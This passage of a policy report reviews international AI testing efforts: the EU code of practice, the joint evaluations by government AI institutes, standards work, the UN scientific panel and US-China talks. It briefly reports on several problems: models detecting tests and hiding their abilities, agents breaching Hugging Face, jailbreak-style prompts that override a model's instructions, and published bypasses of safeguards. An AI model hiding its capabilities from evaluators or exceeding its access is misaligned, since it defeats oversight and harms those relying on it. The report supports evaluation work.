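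Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) criticised the same draft on different grounds, calling two of the remaining risk categories among the most problematic and arguing that weaker transparency requirements would hurt smaller organisations. The final code allows small companies to submit less detailed reports. The drafters expected few small companies to fall under the safety chapter, but this depends on the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk, which is more than $10^{25}$ computing operations used to train a model. They warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to raise it or find a better one.

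Supporters compare the code with what companies did before. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that several developers had published no safety policy and that many reports on new models contained no safety evaluations. Compulsory reports and outside testing are a clear improvement on that, even with the exemptions.

The drafters worried more about what would happen after publication. They wanted about 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and warned that its staff were too busy with urgent deadlines to follow new developments in AI. They also recommended reviewing the code about every two years, with emergency changes in rare cases. That may be often enough, since the rules refer to the state of the art and not to particular tests. However, the third draft let companies decide whether to sign an update, so some signatories of the first version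 might not sign a stricter one.

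## The network of government AI institutes and its joint tests

The EU's AI Office also belongs to an international network of government AI institutes, whose members test the same models and compare results. Because the network has no end date, its record is evidence of how well joint testing works, but not of whether a deadline would help.

### Ten members and a new name

The network started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so Chinese and American officials have to discuss testing elsewhere.

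In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

The network dropped the word "safety" from its name. Working on measurement commits governments to less than working on safety, which may have helped keep the United States involved. It had stayed out of that year's joint test of AI agents, but it hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, called the meeting's results a "preliminary consensus" and said that the country's AI testing centre would continue to advocate for American interests in the network.

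The members have published three joint tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for a later one and found none.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Singapore, UK, US | Japan, Singapore, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each part |
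| Tasks | Maths, reading, and knowledge in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages, and hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking |
| Scoring of the language tests | Comparison with known answers | One AI judge and human annotators | Two AI judges and human annotators |

### Three scores on the same maths test

In the 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three gave the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples. The model still scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

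The teams exchanged code and read the model's answers together. They found that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning and that their programs extracted the final answer differently.

An invented problem shows how this can change a score. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 40. How many rolls are left? The model calculates 6 × 12 = 72 and 72 − 40 = 32, then adds that the remaining rolls would fill 2 whole trays. A program that takes the last number in the text records 2. If the length limit stops the model after its first step, the program records 72. Either way, the model gets no credit for a problem it had solved or was solving correctly.

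Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 questions, so the 6.3-point correction equals about 83 answers. Britain remained 1.6 points below the United States, or about 21 answers. That gap is roughly twice the combined standard error of the two scores, so chance might barely explain it. The British team's choice of solved examples might also explain it.

Debugging couldn't remove the differences on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. The American team had spent more time on its prompt and asked the model to reason first. Its score was 82.7, compared with 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain. The score, called F1, combines precision $P$, the share of the model's words that match the reference answer, with recall $R$, the share of the reference answer that the model included:

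$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference answer is "May 1932" and the model replies "It opened in May 1932", precision is 2/5 and recall is 1, so the correct reply scores only 0.57. A prompt that asks for the shortest possible answer would raise the score to 1 without improving the model's reading. The American team's more detailed instructions may have helped partly in this way.

The three reading scores came from deliberate choices about elicitation, so none of them was a mistake. The institutes therefore reported a range of scores across prompting methods. A range describes the model more fully, but a regulator with a single threshold would still have to pick a method.

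### When an AI model marks the answers

The multilingual exercise of February 2025 tested whether two open models handled harmful requests as safely in other languages as in English. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages. Another AI model rated each response, and people at the institutes then rated the responses in the languages they knew.

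*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Both models were usually a little less safe outside English. The AI judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. These disagreements most often arose when an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

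The overall rate of disagreement hides which way the judge errs. Japan's institute published a full breakdown for 400 prompts, which for one model comes to:

| | People: acceptable | People: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: acceptable** | 319 | 40 |
| **Judge: unacceptable** | 0 | 41 |

The judge agreed with the human annotators on the acceptability of 90% of these answers but missed almost half of the unacceptable ones. It missed 19 of the other model's 30 unacceptable answers. A regulator relying on the judge alone would have concluded that the first model gave unacceptable answers 10% of the time, when the annotators found 20%. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them, so annotators who couldn't see the verdicts might have disagreed with the judge more often.

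People also disagreed with one another. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found that a copyright prompt about T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016. The French and English annotators read similar answers about defeating copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the instructions were detailed enough to use. Governments could agree on every step of the scoring and still mark an answer differently because their laws differ or because they disagree about what is dangerous.

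In the same exercise, Britain ran Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tests. Having learned from the pilot, the members agreed on the prompts beforehand, which saved time when they compared results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### Harder tests with agents

An AI agent can use tools to act for its user, so testers have to judge a whole sequence of actions. In July 2025 the institutes gave two models 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but risky, such as posting tweets from a file where one tweet contained a password.

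*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 46% and 23%. These figures understate the models' safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't carry one out. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed during execution. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

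One judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The less accurate judge officially supported only English, so a better choice of judge would probably have given better results. But some cases were hard for anyone. When an agent started a criminal task and then stopped to ask a question, people usually rated its behaviour unsafe, while some judges rated it safe. The annotators also wondered whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) followed this up with a joint evaluation of leaks during ordinary use, when nobody is trying to trick the agent.

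For the hacking tests, Britain, the EU and Australia ran two other models on 40 difficult tasks and 79 easier ones. They first used the same settings, then changed them one at a time. Most changes had no significant effect, a more encouraging result than the pilot's. Increasing the randomness of the output made one model perform worse. The same model used up its text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts at the difficult tasks, but doubling the allowance hardly helped. That may not hold for newer models, since the network's later guidance cites British research in which larger allowances raised success rates on hacking tasks.

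The number of attempts mattered more. In ten attempts at each of the 79 easier tasks, one model had both successes and failures on 45 of them. Its score would be much higher if one success counted as a pass than if testers averaged all ten attempts. The uncertainty in the average fell over the first five attempts and changed little after that, so five is a practical starting point for future tests.

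### Sharing the work or repeating it

The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues argue that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least part of a test. They acknowledge that the documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

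Dividing the work is efficient among governments that trust one another, but it meant that most members learned much more about how well they agreed on marking than about whether they could reproduce a score. The maths test gave better evidence of reproducibility, because three institutes ran it separately. In the multilingual exercise, Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests. Governments that distrust one another would probably insist on this kind of repetition, much as the seismic experts had four centres analyse the same data in 1991.

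The first two exercises also avoided the hardest access problem, because anyone could download the models. A government would need a rival's permission to test that rival's unreleased model.

### Eight points of agreement

In February 2026 the members published their points of agreement, most of which are hard to object to. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, testers should:

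- set a clear objective before they start
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- match elicitation to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use
- check the results for faults
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty and make tests resemble real use
- consider different languages and cultures

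They left five questions open. The most important for regulation is whether evaluations should use a risk model, which is a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. Suppose an AI model does well in a virology exam. With a risk model, testers would ask who might misuse this knowledge, what prevents them now, and whether the AI model's answers would help them overcome it. Without one, testers know only that the AI model is good at virology. The objection at San Diego was that some evaluations, such as public benchmarks, don't measure risk. A risk model also requires governments to agree on which harms matter, which is harder than agreeing how to mark an exam.

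The other questions were what to test first when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a complete product. Individual institutes published their answers in July. According to AISI, France's institute advised testers to start from the decision the results will inform and to begin with light tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing the applications built on models, because those are what people use.

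### What the best practice document settles

In July 2026, the members of the network (NAAIMES) completed their first guidance for outside testers, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers the automated scoring of existing tests, mostly tests of ability, but not how to design a test or interpret the result. It also leaves out several subjects that safety rules depend on heavily: agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. The members plan to work on agents next.

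Within this narrow scope, the document gives fairly firm advice on checks and records, but leaves testers many of the choices that affect the score:

| Subject | What testers should do | What they can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Use the same criteria and graders for all the models they compare | Whether to average attempts or count any success |
| Elicitation | Use separate data for adjusting the prompts and for the final score | Prompts and reasoning effort, and whether all models get the same ones |
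| Safeguards | Record whether they are on and explain why | On or off |
| AI judges | Check a sample against human ratings | Whether to use a judge, and how much disagreement to accept |
| Sample size | Report the uncertainty | Number of questions and repetitions |
| Records | Keep full logs, with the model version and settings | How many settings to try before the final run |

The document recommends small trial runs, reading the model's answers, and investigating large differences from published scores. If the three institutes had done this in 2024, they would probably have caught the error in Singapore's maths score. But the reading scores could still have differed by nine points, because the members deliberately let prompting vary with the purpose of the test. By the same reasoning, testers could defend using either the standard harness or the adapter for ARC-AGI-3.

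Keeping the data separate is good practice, since a tester who adjusts a prompt on the final questions will overstate the model's ability, but it makes the final score less precise. As a starting point, the document suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjusting prompts and 20% to 30% for the final score. If a model answers 75% of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With only 25 questions, it rises to about 17. The document calls the split a rule of thumb and says that a tester with a very large set can use a smaller share for adjustment. Many tests of dangerous abilities are small, though, so imprecise scores will be common.

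### How much to disclose

The members agree that others should be able to repeat an evaluation, but they disagree on how much testers should publish. The maths test is a good argument for openness, because Singapore's published score would have been more than six points too low if the institutes hadn't shared their code and logs. Openness also helps readers judge whether one model is really better than another, which they can't tell from the scores alone. Canada's government gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better.

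But full disclosure would reveal dangerous test items and let developers train on the rest. Publishing successful ways around a model's safeguards would show attackers how to bypass them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by the Canadian institute, adds that developers can generate new training questions from the published ones, so holding back a small part of a test may not be enough.

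The Canadian proposal makes openness the default and varies the detail by audience. The public would learn a test's purpose, method, settings and uncertainty, along with any conflicts of interest. Governments and other trusted organisations could receive more sensitive material under controls. The developer might need to see exactly how its model failed. For a test with dangerous content, the public would get a description of how experts wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with harmless examples.

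This looks like a sensible compromise among ten friendly members. A commission with rival governments would first have to decide which of them to trust, and any government left out could reasonably doubt scores it could not check. The commission could partly address this by having both sides practise on harmless tests with full disclosure, then run the dangerous ones separately and share only scores and settings. That would show whether both sides could follow the same procedure, although nobody outside could check the most important results.

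The network itself hasn't always been open. The report on the multilingual exercise names the two models but mostly leaves out which one got which result, and the report on agents doesn't name its models. Withholding these details kept attention on the methods and avoided a ranking, but outsiders can't repeat the agent test exactly.

### From guidance to formal standards

Singapore is also trying to get a testing method into an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which it proposed. The standard covers generative AI systems that take and produce text, and it includes benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) names a Singaporean starter kit for testing AI applications as one of the standard's foundations. The network's best practice document cites the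 same kit, so Singapore's methods are reaching both the network and ISO/IEC.

China's participation gives the ISO committee one advantage over the network. More than 35 national bodies, including those of China and the United States, were due to attend its April 2026 meeting in Singapore, which had the proposal on its agenda.

The standard is at an early stage. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, lists it as a new proposal in June 2025 (*ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*), and Germany's, DIN, gives 12 September 2025 as the start of the project (*Artificial intelligence*). ISO lists it as an approved work item with a working group draft but no publication date. ISO usually allows projects 18 to 36 months, which would mean publication between March 2027 and September 2028. It will be a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still in development and which requires less agreement than a full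 international standard.

Singapore called the proposal the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. But the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, had approved a recommendation on a closely related subject a year earlier. *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), numbered F.748.44, sets out how to benchmark foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products. The study group consented to it in January 2025, and ITU gave final approval less than two months later, on 16 March.

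According to ITU, the recommendation's sections cover understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, and it includes both automated and manual evaluation. No section is devoted to dangerous abilities such as hacking, so the recommendation looks more useful for comparing products than for safety rules. ITU approved a companion recommendation, F.748.77, in December 2025 and lists the ISO committee on AI among the groups it liaised with.

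No government appears to require testers to use the network's methods. The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) presents the document as help for testers. The European code of practice comes closest to a legal link because, as NAAIMES notes in a footnote, it requires valid and reproducible evaluations. A company could use the network's advice to meet that requirement, but the code came out a year before the document and doesn't depend on it. ISO and ITU texts are also voluntary.

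## The UN advisory body, the UN scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report

The network of AI institutes has only ten members. In 2024 a UN advisory group examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the declaration from the Bletchley summit, and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI, both meant to serve every country. The panel assesses what scientists know about AI, including how well anyone can test it, but it doesn't write or run tests.

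### Seven recommendations and what became of them

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI for twelve months from 26 October 2023. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The body had a fixed term, like an expert commission, but it studied how the world should govern AI, a question far too broad for it to produce a test method. Its report *Governing AI for Humanity* made seven recommendations in September 2024.

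| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Adopted in 2025, with an annual report and optional briefs instead of quarterly digests |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Adopted as a yearly meeting of up to two days |
| AI standards exchange | Reduced to a searchable catalogue |
| Network of training and computing centres | More than 20 countries have nominated centres |
| Global fund for AI | Still under discussion |
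| Global framework for AI training data | No such framework appears to exist |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | An office for digital technology does some of the work |

The recommendations that needed little money fared best. The advisory body estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year. In the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement of September 2024, governments responded by asking Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options", according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. He delivered them in July 2025 in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025). In February 2026 he was still calling for the fund, now with a target of $3 billion (UN News, 2026). The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that he promised recommendations soon, and gives the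 number of countries that have nominated centres.

The advisory body wanted governments to use the policy dialogue to voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. This would have been one of the dialogue's more useful functions, but the General Assembly's resolution doesn't mention incidents. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and included a presentation of the scientific panel's first report, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). The dialogue's formal product is a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs.

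### From a standards forum to a catalogue

The standards exchange was the closest of the seven recommendations to a commission on evaluation standards. The advisory body had counted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from three in 2018, and found that the organisations publishing them had not agreed on definitions of words such as "fairness" and "safety". It proposed bringing these organisations together with companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel. They would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, debate the quality of those standards, and identify gaps.

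The standards bodies built the register but did not include the debate. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a database, run with ISO, IEC and others, that gave access to more than 700 standards and technical reports. The number had passed 870 by the time of ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*. Users can search by industry or application and see drafts as well as finished texts, and the exchange also offers news and training courses. ITU traces the project to the Global Digital Compact, while the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance Includes Impactful Contributions* (2025) credits the advisory body's report with having "created the impetus". Both can be right, since the compact and the report appeared in the same month.

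A government official should be able to find ITU's recommendation on foundation models in the catalogue, along with the draft ISO/IEC standard that Singapore proposed, but would have to work out alone whether a good score under one means anything under the other. A catalogue was probably easier to agree on because no organisation had to let its rivals judge its work. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four joint commitments that ISO, IEC and ITU made at a summit in December 2025. They concern social effects, human rights, wider participation and training, and none commits the three organisations to reconciling competing tests.

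### Forty scientists and a disputed vote

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members with three-year terms. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, based on existing research. The mandate covers only civilian uses of AI, which is an awkward limit for studying dangerous abilities because a model that can break into a hospital's computers can probably break into an army's.

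Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. At most two can share a nationality or an employer. The secretary-general proposed the whole list of members after an open call, and the Assembly then voted on it. According to the Inquirer, Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States demanded the vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Only Paraguay joined it in voting against. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying that he helped manage a state-owned bank. The Inquirer reports that the United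 States also complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

The selection rules address part of that complaint, but governments voted on the full list, so they could not reject one person without rejecting everyone. Two Americans and two Chinese scientists sit on the panel, so the American vote did not deprive it of American expertise, though the vote may make it easier for Washington to ignore the findings.

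### What the panel found about testing

The panel's members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, according to its website. They published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after their terms began. The first of the report's eight main findings is that AI abilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them.

The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes several problems with AI testing. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models and mostly decide what results governments see. Models can memorise published answers. Tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. The best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, and the best score on the FrontierMath test rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A model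 may also detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do. AI agents are harder to test because testers have to follow long chains of actions and sometimes the interaction of several agents.

The panel discusses three partial remedies. Testers can replace fixed questions with tasks in changing environments, although these cost more to build. They can examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception, but for closed models this requires companies to give trusted outsiders deeper access. Developers can monitor models after release, but they have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, and nobody can monitor a downloaded model in the same way.

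The panel was firmer than the network of institutes on how to test a complete product. It concluded that testers must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone.

The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments can act now on weak evidence, or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. Suppose twelve months pass between the last result that a report includes and a government's decision based on it. With a doubling time of $d$ months, the tasks would meanwhile have grown by a factor of:

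$$2^{12/d}$$

That is a factor of about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and 8 for four months. Faster reports would shorten the delay but not remove it. Governments could also decide in advance how they would respond to particular test results, which would at least save the time they now spend arguing afterwards. The panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", but doesn't say how much evidence is enough to act on.

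The panel strongly emphasised weak testing, so it is surprising that none of the briefs it proposes is specifically about testing models. The proposed briefs cover child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance, among other subjects. The list is open, so the panel could still add a brief on testing. The preliminary report also ends with seven areas where the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions, such as employment and the environment, but evaluation methods are not among them.

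### The International AI Safety Report

The UK commissioned the other main assessment, the International AI Safety Report, at the Bletchley summit in 2023 with a one-year mandate. Governments let the project continue after the first full edition in early 2025, and the second came out in February 2026.

More than 100 AI experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that the country's adviser came from its national science agency and that the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Nominating an adviser is a fairly weak form of support, because the experts control the text and a government can back the project without accepting its findings.

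The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report warns that tests often fail to predict real-world performance. The UN panel cites it for the claim that safety assurance largely depends on "developer goodwill", and for the evidence dilemma. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. Because of these links, agreement between the two bodies about evaluations is not independent confirmation. The panel's agreement still adds some weight, because members from countries with little involvement in the Safety Report, including Russia, had a chance to object.

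### Describing a dispute without settling it

Suppose a government asks either body how well GPT-6.2 Astra does on ARC-AGI-3. The experts could report its scores on the standard harness and with OpenAI's adapter, explain why they differ, and note that specialists disagree about which score matters more. They could not tell the government which score to write into a law, because that depends on what the law is for, and the UN panel's mandate rules out prescribing policy. The panel also cannot commission an experiment to settle the question, since its task is to analyse existing research.

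This restraint means the panel can keep working with both sides of the dispute. If it chose the evaluation harness, it would help some companies and the countries that host them, and the losers would have good reason to attack its independence. But the protection is limited, since the United States objected to the panel before it had written anything, even though its mandate already barred it from regulating.

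Some disputes about tests are also factual. In the institutes' first joint test, Singapore's maths score was more than six points too low until the teams compared their code and logs. Reporting only that estimates ranged from 89.9% to 96.4% would have been accurate but not very useful. The experts can identify which differences come from mistakes, chance or deliberate choices about elicitation, without telling any government what to do.

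On economics, the UN scientific panel cites a survey of forecasts which found that experts disagree mostly about how the economy will absorb AI, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Researchers can use that finding to decide what to study. A similar breakdown of disagreements about test scores would fit the panel's mandate, which includes identifying urgent gaps in knowledge. An assessment body is more credible when it takes no position on thresholds, but being vague about methods doesn't add to its credibility.

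The panel could also be clearer about its own disagreements. The preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and members need not endorse every point, but readers can't tell who rejected what. In February, Britain had asked the panel to agree on how it would handle differences of opinion and to publish the rules. Ireland's dissent from the Safety Report was published, so readers could at least see where one government stood.

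### Definition, duplication and delay

The panel describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. This description is too loose for deciding what to test. Software that follows hand-written rules may not count because it doesn't learn, yet a government could well want to test it. The description also doesn't settle whether a chatbot and the search engine it uses are one system or two.

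In the panel's defence, a scientific survey doesn't need a definition as precise as a law's, and the panel calls AI "a moving target". The part of its definition about inferring outputs closely resembles the definition that the OECD and the EU's AI Act use, so many governments have already accepted something similar. The experts on autonomous weapons needed years to agree on a description of one kind of system. Whoever writes an evaluation standard can supply the narrower definition it would need.

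The complaint about duplication is fairer, because the panel and the Safety Report cover much of the same material on testing, and good scientists have limited time for unpaid committees. The panel answers that other assessments have a narrower membership or subject, or no secure future. It also covers the benefits of AI and its effects on farming, health care and neglected languages, which the Safety Report largely leaves out. These subjects matter more to many governments than the hacking abilities of the newest models. The panel's answer is convincing for its work as a whole but weaker for its pages on evaluation.

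The third complaint is that the panel is too slow. Its first comprehensive report isn't due until 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and within three months of the preliminary report, ARC-AGI-3 had gone from very hard to nearly solved. The panel is aware of the problem, and describes older results on AI research tasks as "a floor, not a ceiling" because models had improved since then. It produced the preliminary report quickly and can publish briefs between annual reports. But even monthly reports would have had trouble keeping up with individual scores, so the panel's time is better spent studying why tests fail, since the reasons change more slowly.

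### Scientists alone or with governments

Before the UN settled the panel's design, researchers proposed ways to combine independent science with government participation. After a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single body could be fast, rigorous and politically accepted at once, so they recommended two reports. Governments would help to write a broad UN report over several years, much as they do for the climate panel, while independent scientists would produce a narrow annual report on the risks of advanced AI. The network of AI institutes, the OECD or the International Science Council could host the second report. The groups producing the reports would share some advisers and events but stay separate.

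Critics have accused the climate panel of softening its predictions to reach political compromises. Pouget and colleagues thought involving governments in the UN report was worth this risk, as long as the separate scientific report existed. They also mentioned a lighter model, the UN-linked panel on biodiversity, where governments help set the scope and approve the summary with less line-by-line scrutiny.

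A second Oxford proposal tried to combine both aims in one body. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a council of 40 governments above a committee of 15 to 20 experts. Committee members could not have current ties to industry or government, although each of four working groups could include up to three people with industry links. The committee would draft an annual report that included every credible position. Any government on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would require a two-thirds majority.

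A two-thirds majority of the 40 members is 27 votes, so a government that wanted to weaken a finding about its own companies would need 26 allies. Under a consensus rule, it could hold up the text alone. The weak point is final approval, which would also need two-thirds if the council couldn't reach consensus. Fourteen governments could therefore block the whole report, though they couldn't change its text on their own.

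| | Who writes | What governments can do to the text | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | Scientists | Approve the summary line by line | Five to seven years |
| Carnegie proposal for the UN | Scientists with governments | Approve it in a similar way | Several years |
| Oxford proposal | 15 to 20 experts | Add dissents, or amend by two-thirds | One year |
| UN panel as created | 40 members | Nothing | One year |
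| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts | Comment through advisers | About one year |

Morse and colleagues also wanted one working group to suggest "possible thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risk". This would have brought the panel much closer to agreeing evaluation standards. But it would also have drawn a scientific body into arguments about acceptable risk, and governments would probably have fought harder over who sat on it.

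The General Assembly adopted neither the council nor the thresholds. Governments appoint the panel's members and can question its co-chairs up to twice a year, but they have no say over the text of its reports. Pouget and colleagues had warned against roughly this design because a UN process led by scientists might water down the discussion of risk and still fail to win political support. The worry about watering down looks exaggerated so far, since the preliminary report puts the failure of testing first and discusses loss of control at length. The American vote makes the worry about political support more credible, although a government that rejects the UN's authority over AI might not have joined a council either.

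Governments will get another chance to change the arrangement when they review the Global Digital Compact, during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Before that, the second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Canadian research institute that Bengio founded. The Dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, and the results will feed into the review. At the review, governments may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue, well before the panel members' terms end in February 2029. They could also request something narrower, such as a group with a deadline for agreeing on a single test method.

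## The United States and China on testing advanced AI

Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models. The two governments could set up a group without waiting for the UN and give it one technical question and a deadline. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI, and the US treasury secretary said he expected them to compare how they test models before release. American researchers have suggested questions that experts from both countries could work on together. But as of early December 2026 neither government appears to have appointed experts to do this, so a joint commission remains a proposal.

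### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. An official from the White House's National Security Council and a State Department technology envoy led the American side, while China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking" at the meeting. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed. The Asia Society mainly blames the choice of generalists to run the talks. That may be part of the reason, but a new president could have dropped talks between testers just as easily.

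In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to try again to cooperate on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry announced an "intergovernmental dialogue" and that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, promised a "protocol" to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors". Specialists have since cited the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason the two governments should be able to warn each other quickly.

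Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the private talks with Trump's public position that week. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, while Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of a summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice.

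The summit nevertheless created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The dialogue was to meet again by November. The summit also created a channel for communicating about incidents, but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other. Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that, according to the Chinese account, Xi also spoke of jointly preventing the misuse of AI.

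Bessent brought up testing in November, shortly before the next summit. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would be well short of agreeing a standard, since each side could explain how it tests models without changing its methods.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

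Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. The main result on AI concerned its military use. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed never to let AI launch a major military operation without human involvement. The American international broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

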